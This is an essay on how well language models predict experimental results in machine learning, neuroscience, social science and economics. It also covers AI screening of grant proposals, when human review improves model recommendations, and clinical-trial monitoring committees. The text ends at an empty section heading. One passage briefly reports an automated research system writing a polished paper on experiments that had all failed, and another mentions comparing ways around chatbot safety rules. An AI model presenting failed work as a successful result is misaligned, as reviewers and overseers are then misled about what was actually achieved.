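Choosing an experiment partly involves predicting its result. A researcher with 20 ideas and time to try three wants to know which will work. Machine learning is a convenient field for testing such predictions because experiments produce results quickly.

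In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language models and people to compare pairs of research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules, and say which had performed better in published tests. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it read related papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without that training, the best models available did no better than guessing.

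For a human baseline, the team recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each pair. On 45 pairs, the experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time and the trained system 64.4%. The human score rises only to 60% if the best expert on each topic is picked after the results are known.

The gap between the system and the majority vote is seven pairs out of 45, so luck could account for much of it. The experts had relevant experience and spent about nine minutes on each judgment, but they did no better than chance. Using published ideas may have made the task harder, since authors seldom publish an idea that does badly against every rival. The researchers therefore also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

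Newer models do better without special training, though on a different task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict how much a change to a program would raise or lower its score. AI models had proposed the changes, written the code and run the experiments. The best predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 changes. Its R² was 0.49, where 1 would mean that its predictions lined up perfectly with the results and 0 that they were unrelated.

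Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea a predictor ranks first captures a share of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, and that share equals the square root of the predictor's R². If the best idea in a large batch would improve a score by 10 points more than the average idea, running only Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would gain about 7 of those 10 points. This could save a lot of computer time, but it is still worth running several of the top ideas because the best may be ranked third or fourth.

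The 82% probably overstates how useful these predictions would be in practice. The researchers wanted a range of results, so they asked for half the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse. A predictor could therefore get many directions right just by recognizing what an idea was meant to do, whereas a real research team tries only ideas it hopes will help. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large effects, predicting at most about 60% of their size, so they might undervalue a breakthrough. No human experts made the same predictions.

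### Neuroscience, social science and economics

Experiments with animals or people cost more and take longer, so predicting their results accurately is more useful. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test built from the abstracts of recent neuroscience papers. Each question shows two versions of an abstract, the original and one with the results changed. Language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists who rated their expertise on a question highest scored 66%.

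This advantage is larger and clearer than the one in machine learning, but the task is further from a real decision. The experiment had already been run, the method written up and the possible results narrowed to two. A neuroscientist deciding whether to spend two years on a study has to think of the possible results as well as choose between them. The changed abstracts may also read slightly less naturally than the originals. This could have helped the models, because they chose the version to which they assigned a higher probability.

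In social science, Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) used a language model to simulate people's responses in experiments, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. A 2024 preprint covered 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies not yet published, so the model was probably not just reproducing results from its training data.

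A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size wrong. If a model predicts exactly double the true effect of each of ten messages on people's opinions, the correlation is still 1. Bansal and colleagues note that language models tend to overestimate effects in social science, the opposite of what they found in machine learning. Such overestimates matter little to a researcher choosing which message to test first, but a great deal to a charity deciding whether any message is worth paying for.

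*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) directly measured errors in the predicted size of effects. Vivalt collected plans that economists had registered before their results were known, and asked models to forecast how much each program or policy would change an outcome. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all released after the stated cutoff dates of the models that answered them. Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations, so a change in income can be compared with a change in test scores.

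GPT-6 Astra, the newest model she tried, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, but most effects in economics are small, so always forecasting zero would also be fairly close. The model's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its error was therefore about 39% lower than that of the better of these two simple rules.

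Vivalt didn't ask economists to forecast the same effects, so her results can't show that the models would be more accurate than economists. She found that the models' uncertainty estimates were fairly good, with their 80% ranges containing the result roughly 80% of the time. Effects with wide ranges were harder to predict.

Those ranges could help researchers choose experiments. Suppose a government will introduce a tutoring program if it raises test scores by at least 0.10 standard deviations. If the model forecasts an effect between 0.25 and 0.35, a trial is unlikely to change the decision, so the money might do more good elsewhere. If it forecasts an effect between −0.05 and 0.30, the trial could easily determine whether the government introduces the program. Ranking experiments by how likely they are to succeed would favor the first trial, even though the government could learn more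 from the second. The government still has to choose the 0.10 threshold, and someone has to check from time to time that the confident forecasts are right.

Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results are so easy to forecast, and whether they should be more ambitious. A model can help identify which results would be surprising, but it is less clear that it can identify which of those surprises would matter.

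### Forecasting what researchers will study

One way to test how well a model chooses research questions is to check whether scientists later take up the questions it suggests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 52 machine learning topics in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*. They gave a language model papers published up to a certain date and had it propose five ideas. They then searched papers from roughly the next four months for matches, using another language model as the judge. They repeated this for 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 rounds.

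When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, worked from a summary of the recent literature, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of rounds. The rate was 76% for GPT-4.1 and only 53% for Qwen3.5-9B, which is from a newer generation of the Qwen family.

But Qwen2.5-14B may have scored well partly because its ideas were vague. An idea like "make language models reason more reliably" is almost certain to match a later paper, while a proposal for a particular training method on a particular kind of problem may match none even if it is excellent. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how general a sample of the ideas were, without showing it the later papers. On a scale from 0 to 12, the average was 6.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.6 for GPT-4.1, both using summaries. In the sample, 41% of the most general ideas matched a later paper, compared with 21% of the most specific. Qwen2.5-14B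 kept its advantage under a stricter matching rule, so vagueness may not explain all of it, but Li and colleagues say they can't tell how much of it vagueness explains.

In an earlier version of the test, human judges also had trouble deciding whether a paper matched an idea, with a kappa of only 0.135, not far above chance. The benchmark has no human forecasters, so it can't show whether a model anticipates a field better than the people who work in it.

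Even a perfect forecast of what scientists will study would be little help in deciding what they should study. Researchers choose questions for many reasons besides importance, such as a new dataset, a fashionable method, a call for proposals or the need to publish before a contract ends. Suppose that next year 300 papers report gains of a fraction of a point on a popular chatbot test, and two report the cause of a rare childhood disease. A model that predicts the 300 gets a far better score than one that predicts the two. If nobody studies the disease because no funder supports the work, a model that recommends studying it gets no credit.

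Using such forecasts to award money would also make them partly self-fulfilling. If a funder supports the topics that a model predicts will grow, those topics will grow, and the forecast will appear correct. This is the selective labels problem again, since nobody sees how the topics the funder passed over would have done with funding. Li and colleagues write that a match shows only that later work is consistent with a forecast, and they don't treat it as a measure of scientific value.

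### Screening grant proposals

Funders have to choose between research questions before they know which will matter, so they ask other scientists, who often disagree. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with several reviewers for each application. The reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better, which suggests that choosing among good proposals depends partly on chance. The study doesn't show whether reviewers can recognize a really bad proposal, because all 25 applications had won funding, some only after revision.

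Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation has tried using an algorithm for the easier part of selecting proposals in its health research program, which is finding those unlikely to survive peer review. The algorithm flags these for removal before they reach the reviewers. People check the flagged proposals and can put them back into the competition. The foundation described the pilot and its ethics in a 2024 article, *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*.

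The foundation has people check the proposals the model removes, because otherwise nobody would read a strong proposal that the model removed by mistake. Reviewers will probably reject any weak proposal the model lets through, though reading it takes some of their time.

An example with invented numbers shows which errors to count. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which its reviewers would fund 50. The model flags 300 for removal, including 5 of those 50. People checking the list restore 60, including 4 of the 5. The funder then avoids 240 full reviews and loses one proposal that it would have funded. Without the check, it would have avoided 300 reviews and lost five such proposals. To measure how many fundable proposals are lost after the check in practice, the funder would have to send a random sample of the removed proposals to full review without telling the reviewers which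 ones they were.

These error rates measure agreement with the reviewers, so they wouldn't reveal a prejudice the model had learned from reviewers' past decisions, such as one against unfamiliar methods. The people who check the model's list may share the prejudice and so miss it. Reviewers also agree little about which proposals are good, so a model could copy their decisions without choosing well. Screening out the weakest proposals is easier to defend, because reviewers are more likely to agree on those.

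Major funders have restricted reviewers' use of AI. In June 2023, the NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques. That December, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload any part of a proposal to AI tools it had not approved. UK Research and Innovation, the United Kingdom's main public research funder, announced in 2024 that assessors must not use generative AI in their assessments.

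These rules are mostly about confidentiality and responsibility, and don't depend on whether the models judge well. An applicant's unpublished idea could leak if a reviewer pasted it into a public chatbot, and the funder wants to know that the named reviewer did the reviewing. A funder that runs a model on its own computers avoids the leak, but still has to explain to a rejected applicant who made the decision and why.

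### How long it takes to learn who is better

The faster an organization gets feedback, the sooner it can rely on its own results instead of general arguments about people and models. Suppose one way of choosing has a true success rate of 16% and another 9%, about the difference in the antibiotic searches. An organization would need around 325 choices from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A laboratory that tests 100 compounds a week could do this in less than two months. A funder that awards 100 grants a year would need more than six years, plus the time for the projects to finish. A company that nominates six clinical candidates a year would need over a century.

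A laboratory can test whether chemists or models choose compounds better by dividing the picks between them and counting the hits. It can then give more of the choices to whichever does better, as long as people set the target and occasionally test some compounds that both rejected. If a new model arrives, the laboratory can repeat the test.

Using models to choose experiments requires more caution, and how much depends on the field. In machine learning, a team can use a model to order the ideas it tries, because a bad prediction usually wastes only a few hours. In a two-year study of patients or schoolchildren, the team will have far fewer results to learn from. Vivalt's results suggest that a model's forecast is still useful there, but it would rest mostly on evidence from other people's experiments. The team should therefore be slower to drop a study just because a model predicts it will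 fail.

Choosing research questions is also difficult because people may disagree about how to score the results, and more data can't settle that disagreement. A funder may have hundreds of finished projects, but one board member may judge them by patents, another by lives saved, and a third by how many scientists changed their minds. Training a model on any one of these measures would in effect favor that measure over the others. How to weigh them depends on what the board wants the money to achieve. If the board agrees on a measure, a model can estimate how well each proposal is likely to do on it, and the funder can check those estimates later.

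Slow feedback makes it hard for people, as well as algorithms, to learn which research questions are worth choosing, so it isn't evidence that people choose them well. Their disagreement over grants also gives little reason for confidence. The stronger reason to leave this choice with people is that donors, taxpayers and patients have different claims on research and can demand an explanation from a board that ignores them.

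## Whether human review improves a model's recommendation

In a common compromise, the model recommends and a person decides. Sanofi's committees use Plai this way. This leaves someone accountable for each decision, but it improves the decisions only if that person can tell the model's mistakes from its correct recommendations.

### When a reversal helps

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 70 are right, and a reviewer reverses 20. If the reviewer picks those 20 at random, the model will have been right in about 14 of them and wrong in 6. The reversals then spoil 14 decisions and fix 6, which leaves 62 right. If the model was wrong in 14 of the 20, the reversals fix 14 and spoil 6, which leaves 78 right. In general, if the reviewer reverses n recommendations and w of them were wrong, the number of right decisions changes by

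w − (n − w) = 2w − n.

Human review raises accuracy only when the model was wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer reversed. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still raise accuracy if most of those reversals are correct.

Reviewers need stronger evidence to justify reversing a model's recommendation as models become more accurate. If the model is right 70% of the time, a warning sign justifies a reversal only if it appears more than 2.3 times (70/30) as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. The ratio must exceed 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. Finding mislabeled samples behind a project's best result would probably justify a reversal, but a vague unease about the project probably would not.

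Counting right decisions is misleading when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Let F be the cost of a futile trial and S the cost of stopping a drug that would have worked. If q is the share of reversed cases in which the model was wrong, turning "go" into "stop" pays when

q > S/(S + F),

and turning "stop" into "go" pays when q > F/(S + F). With F at $21 million, the average cost of a phase 2 trial, and S at an invented $189 million, the first threshold is 90% and the second is 10%.

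A reviewer could therefore lower the model's accuracy and still help the company. If the reviewer changes 20 "stop" recommendations to "go" and 4 of the drugs work, the number of right decisions falls from 70 to 58. But the company gains $756 million from the four drugs and wastes $336 million on the other 16 trials.

The company could get much of this benefit without a reviewer by building the costs into the model's decision threshold, so that it recommends "go" whenever a drug's chance of success is above 10%. Reversing a "stop" would then improve the decision only if the reviewer had information about the drug that the model lacked.

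### Experiments on people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

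On average, the combinations of people and models beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of about 6 points over people alone and a loss of about 2 points against the better of the two. A company that compares its committee's decisions only with those it made before it had the model will detect only the gain.

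When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination of the two did better than the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone outperformed the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One group of researchers ran the same procedure on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People could have scored 73% by accepting every recommendation, so they must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

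The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as go/no-go decisions. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images. That gain could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the difference between the two types of task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference.

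Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the first set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Excluding eight outlier experiments reduced that second gap to 0.20.

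The second figure comes from only 54 experiments. The main analysis covers 451, but most of them didn't measure how the AI performed alone, so they can't show whether the person improved on its performance. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people working alone, which may mean that researchers are more likely to publish favorable results.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied so much that the average can't predict what will happen in a particular company. Still, two largely separate sets of studies both found that human review usually worsens decisions when the model performs better than the reviewer.

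### Evidence from research itself

Few of these experiments resemble a scientist reviewing a model's advice. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In that study, 35 student teams wrote one-page proposals for machine learning research, some with an AI partner and some with only human partners. Human reviewers rated the two groups' proposals almost equally, with a difference of 0.04 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40). The groups worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, and no AI wrote proposals alone, so the study is weak evidence about what the students added.

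The human reviewers saw no advantage in the proposals written with AI, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated them higher. A company that asks a language model to judge whether people and AI work well together may therefore get too favorable an answer.

A language model may also be a poor substitute for the human reviewer. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested five models on cases in which a person had corrected an AI system's research plan. Given the original and corrected plans, the models chose the corrected one 39% of the time on average, and four of the five chose the original more often. OpenAI's Astra did best, choosing the corrected plan at most 63.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for people.

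These results suggest that people notice problems in research plans that models miss. But the test used only cases where a person had overruled the AI, and it counted the corrected plan as the right answer, so it can't show how often people wrongly overrule a good plan.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) is a case study in which climate researchers wrote a report with an AI assistant and added most of the final content themselves. None fully trusted the assistant. When asked afterward whether the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. These answers are weak evidence about anchoring, because people often deny that an anchor affected them.

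None of these studies used real results to compare the accuracy of scientists alone, a model alone, and scientists reviewing the model's forecasts. The general experiments are therefore still the best guide to go/no-go decisions, but a company would need to check whether the findings apply to its own committee.

### Trusting a model too much or too little

A reviewer can fail by rejecting right recommendations or by accepting wrong ones, which automation bias encourages. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience reduced this drop, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

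Algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, produces the opposite failure. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in a 2015 paper. In one experiment, participants used application data to forecast how well business school students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and learned how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results tolerated its errors less than a person's and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts.

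If a model is right 70 times in 100, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation spends time without changing that figure, while one who loses trust in the model and reverses half the recommendations at random lowers it to 50. So when people make the final choice and the combination does worse than the model alone, bad reversals must be the cause. Accepting too much can still make people do worse than they would have on their own, as may have happened with the radiologists.

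Both failures can occur in the same committee. Its members might approve 30 recommendations with little thought, see the 31st fail badly, and then distrust the next 10. Their trust would not depend on whether a given recommendation was right in either period.

In a later study by Dietvorst and his colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. A company could let a committee move a model's probability by up to five percentage points. With a threshold of 28%, the committee could then turn a forecast of 25% into a "go" but not a forecast of 10%. This would limit the damage from bad adjustments, but it would also block justified adjustments of more than five points, so the company would need a separate procedure for discoveries like the mislabeled samples.

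### Combining separate judgments

A person can contribute without reviewing the model's answer, most simply by writing down a forecast first. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to end up agreeing with it, whether or not the AI was right. Writing an answer first protects a person's independence, but the person may then hold on to a wrong answer.

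The company can avoid that problem by combining the two forecasts with a formula instead of asking the person to reconcile them. Averaging helps when the two make different errors, as it did with pairs of doctors, but it can hurt accuracy if one forecaster is much worse. Suppose the model's errors have a variance of 1, the person's have a variance of 4, and the errors are unrelated. A plain average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the model 80% of the weight and the person 20% lowers the variance to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.80, which is better than either forecaster alone.

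Even a much less accurate person can therefore improve a model's forecast, but the benefit disappears if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, the person's forecast should get no weight once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried a related method on neuroscientists. They used experts' and language models' answers on BrainBench, the test with real and altered abstracts, along with the experts' confidence ratings. They fitted a regression that weighted each participant's answer based on past accuracy and confidence in that case.

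The arithmetic is simplest when two forecasters state accurate probabilities and make unrelated errors. If the model gives version A a 70% chance of being real, its odds are 7 to 3 for A. If the neuroscientist is 90% sure of version B, the odds are 9 to 1 for B. Combining them gives odds of about 3.9 to 1 for B, or a 79% chance. If the neuroscientist were only 60% sure, the combined forecast would give A a 61% chance.

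The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. The benefit became unreliable when the researchers ignored confidence. The experts helped because they found different questions difficult than the models did, and because they were more often right when they felt sure.

This is the most encouraging result for human judgment among scientists, but it came from a setup that involved no review. The researchers also deliberately used Llama 2 models that were not the best available, and questions on which the gap between people and models was relatively small. They acknowledge that a person may have little to add to a far superior model. Executives who judge late-stage trials and get little feedback may also have poorly calibrated confidence.

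### Letting the model hand over cases

The model can also decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this learning to defer, a term that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018. The system learns from past cases that record both the right answer and what a person decided. For each new case, it estimates m, the chance that the model is right, and h, the chance that the person is. To maximize accuracy, it should hand the case over when

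h > m.

If a mistake costs L and asking the person costs R, the condition becomes (h − m)L > R.

For example, a model might correctly judge 80% of projects on familiar targets and 50% of those on new ones, while a committee correctly judges 65% of each. Out of 100 projects, 80 of them on familiar targets, the model alone would get 74 right and the committee alone 65. If the committee judged the 20 projects on new targets and the model judged the rest, together they would get 64 + 13 = 77 right.

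A model's low confidence isn't enough reason to defer to a person, because the person may be no more accurate. If the committee were also right about only half of the projects on new targets, sending it those projects would take time without improving the decisions.

Learning to defer fits the general finding that people help where they are the better judges. In their update, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. They treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in their earlier analysis assigned parts of a task in advance, and these showed a small average gain that could easily be chance.

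The method needs many cases with known outcomes. A laboratory could soon learn which kinds of compounds its chemists judge better than its model does. A company choosing phase 2 trials would have too few results to do this. It could still write a simple rule by hand, such as sending every project on a new target to the committee, and revise the rule as results come in.

### When and how often people step in

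In a long research project, a person could step in at dozens of points. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven arrangements for human involvement. Their system takes a machine learning question through 23 stages, from searching the literature to checking the finished paper's citations. They ran it on ten topics under each arrangement and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptable.

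| Where the system received human guidance | Usable papers out of 10 | Acceptable papers | Average score of usable papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Literature, hypotheses and experiment design | 8 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Results, draft and final check | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Literature, experiment design and final check | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Eight stages at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.9 |
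| Six key stages, plus pauses when the system was unsure | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that human guidance at six key stages produced the best papers, and that requiring approval at every stage did little better than using three checkpoints. They conclude that a few well-placed interventions are better than full autonomy or constant supervision.

They describe individual runs that show why both early and late guidance matter. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. Late guidance stopped papers from claiming more than their results supported, but it couldn't supply results that an earlier stage had failed to produce.

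The experiment is weaker evidence about human oversight than the table suggests, because no people took part and the researchers wrote the interventions in advance. The main reason to expect constant approval to fail is that reviewers may get tired or careless, and the experiment doesn't test this. The arrangement with 23 interventions received the same guidance as the best arrangement at the six key stages, plus mostly simple approvals elsewhere. It is hard to see why those approvals would lower the score by two points.

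Luck may partly explain the result. Liu and colleagues note that one bad turn can ruin a run, and seven acceptable papers against five is a small difference. In a separate test, they let the system try each topic three times without guidance and kept the best paper. These papers scored 5.6 on average, against 4.0 for single attempts, so repeated attempts can replace some of the guidance. The scoring is also open to doubt because, in the one case they describe in detail, the scores came from the system's own final quality check, which is one of the stages where the best arrangement received guidance.

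By contrast, *PaperClaw* (2026) reports that a second system's papers scored 7 out of 10 both with continuous human feedback and without any, though the two papers were on different topics. Another run without feedback stalled before it produced any measurements, and its paper scored 3. Three papers are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a person helps most by rescuing a project that has gone wrong. If so, a company would benefit more from someone who can spot a stalled or meaningless experiment than from someone who approves every step.

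AutoResearchClaw's method of deciding when to pause for human review resembles learning to defer. The system pauses when its uncertainty is high, and more often at stages where people have frequently overruled it. But it learns from whether people approved its work, not whether they were right. If people approve bad work out of automation bias, the system will learn to pause less often.

### What makes an approval more than a formality

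Requiring human approval can't improve a decision unless the reviewer sees enough evidence to find a mistake. In one of AutoResearchClaw's unguided runs, the system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model and wrote a complete paper, even though all eight gave a result of zero. The numbers passed the automatic check for fabrication because the system had actually recorded them. Someone who read a polished summary might have approved the paper, but a glance at the results would have shown that the experiment had failed. A drug committee would likewise need to see the underlying trial and laboratory data.

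The reviewer also needs time to use that evidence. If checking a recommendation properly takes two hours and a committee member has ten recommendations to approve in an afternoon, most will go through unchecked. The company could have the member check two thoroughly and let the model decide the other eight, or it could hire more reviewers. For decisions that could endanger patients, only hiring more reviewers is acceptable.

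A reviewer's power to refuse depends partly on the effort and consequences of refusing. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a ten-page memo and delays a colleague's bonus, people will approve doubtful projects. Reviewers also need an alternative to approving. In HLER, the system for economic research, a researcher who dislikes all the proposed questions can ask for a new set with different constraints. Zheng and colleagues include the right to escalate, which would let a junior scientist pass a doubtful recommendation to someone with more authority.

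A reviewer with evidence, time and the power to override the model may still make decisions worse, so the company has to check whether review helps. For each decision, it should record the model's recommendation, the person's choice, the reasons for any override, and the result. It can then count how often the model was wrong in the cases people overrode, and weight each kind of mistake by how serious it is. The same question of whether an override improved the decision arises when a committee monitoring a clinical trial departs from a statistical stopping rule.

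A short record of reversals can mislead, because a reviewer whose reversals are right only half the time in the long run would still be right in at least 14 of 20 about 6% of the time. The record will also lack results for projects that people stopped. In the laboratory, the team can avoid this gap by testing both the compound the model chose and the one the chemist preferred.

The record should include approvals as well as reversals, because otherwise a reviewer who approves everything would appear to make no mistakes. A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding a few recommendations that it knows are wrong, much as airport security services show screeners fake images of weapons. If a committee approves most of them, its review adds little protection against errors.

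### Losing the skill to review

People who only review a model's recommendations may gradually lose the ability to do it well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so poor training doesn't explain the drop. But the study was observational, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could.

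Newcomers who rely on a model may never learn to judge its recommendations. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high school students a chatbot while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary version did better on the practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Scientists are in a different position from students learning mathematics, but a young chemist who has only ever approved a model's choices may likewise have trouble recognizing a bad one.

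Most experiments on human review are short, so they provide little evidence about this danger. Vaccaro and colleagues say in their update that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills. A team that does well with a model this year could be worse at catching its mistakes in five years.

A more accurate model gives reviewers fewer mistakes to learn from. Someone who reviews 100 recommendations a year from a model that is right 95% of the time will see about five mistakes. If the results take three years to arrive, the reviewer may not remember the reasons for approving them.

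Regular practice without the model would help. A laboratory could have its chemists make 100 of every 1,000 choices without seeing the model's ranking, then compare the results. If the model is right 80% of the time and the chemists 70%, they will make about ten fewer good choices than the model would have. But the chemists keep making real decisions, and the laboratory learns whether they still have knowledge that the model lacks. For decisions that could harm patients, a committee can practice on old projects whose results its members haven't seen.

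## How clinical trials already combine statistical rules with human committees

For decades, many clinical trials have used both statistical rules and human committees to make decisions that could harm patients. Before the trial begins, statisticians write a rule for when to stop it or which dose to try next. During the trial, a committee decides whether to follow the rule.

### Who sees the results of an unfinished trial

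A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who examine a trial's results while it is running and recommend whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop it. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees because people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively.

The current US guidance is the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). A revised draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is meant to replace it, but in July 2026 the FDA still listed it as not in effect. US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the draft strongly recommends one whenever patients are at risk of death or serious harm.

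A committee usually includes doctors who specialize in the disease and at least one statistician, and it may have as few as three members. Under the draft, members should have no financial ties to the sponsor beyond their pay for this work. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment.

Generally, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see the results for each treatment group. A doctor who knew that the results favored the drug might enroll different patients, and a sponsor who knew might change the analysis to suit the data. The committee can discuss enrollment and dropouts with the sponsor in an open session, but it compares the groups in a closed session.

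This secrecy also limits progression bias. Executives who want a drug to succeed can't argue for a favorable reading of interim results they haven't seen. In an ordinary go/no-go meeting, by contrast, the project's supporters often know the data best.

### Why early stopping takes stronger evidence

Suppose a drug does nothing, and statisticians test for an effect at the 5% significance level both halfway through the trial and at the end. If they report an effect when either test finds one, the chance of a false positive (an apparent benefit or harm) rises from 5% with a single test to about 8%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%.

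In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a common solution, which demands very strong evidence at first and less as the data accumulate. Their boundary applies to z, the observed difference between the groups divided by its standard error. With K equally spaced looks at the data, the boundary at look k is

z = C√(K/k),

where the constant C keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. For two looks, C is 1.977.

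| Method | z needed halfway | z needed at the end | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 5% test at both looks | 1.96 | 1.96 | About 8% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 5% |

The first look uses only about half a percentage point of the permitted 5%, so the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without an interim look. Variants of the method give slightly different boundaries. For example, the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* sets them at 2.95 and 1.96.

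An estimate based on half the patients is less stable, so the drug has to look much better to cross the halfway boundary. Suppose a trial will enroll 1,000 patients in two equal groups, and about 20% of patients overall die. The death rate in the drug group would have to be about 10 percentage points lower to cross the boundary halfway through, compared with 5 points at the end. Stopping early also means learning less about side effects and how long the benefit lasts.

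The statisticians have to set the boundary before they see the results. If a committee could choose it afterward, it could pick one that the drug had already crossed, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. This is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, since it treats exposing patients to a harmful drug as worse than abandoning a safe one. The 2006 guidance recommends telling the committee which group is receiving the drug, partly because a difference that would justify stopping the trial if that group were doing worse might not justify it if the group were doing better.

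A trial may also have a futility rule for stopping when success has become very unlikely. Statisticians often use conditional power, the chance that the completed trial will succeed given the results so far and an assumption about the rest. In the ROME trial of cancer drugs matched to patients' tumors, the plan set the stopping threshold at 5%. *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* reports that conditional power at the interim analysis was 88.7%, and the committee unanimously recommended continuing. The calculation compared a 7.1% response rate among patients on matched drugs with an assumed 5% on standard care, so it depended partly on a number the researchers had chosen when planning the trial.

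### When a committee departs from the boundary

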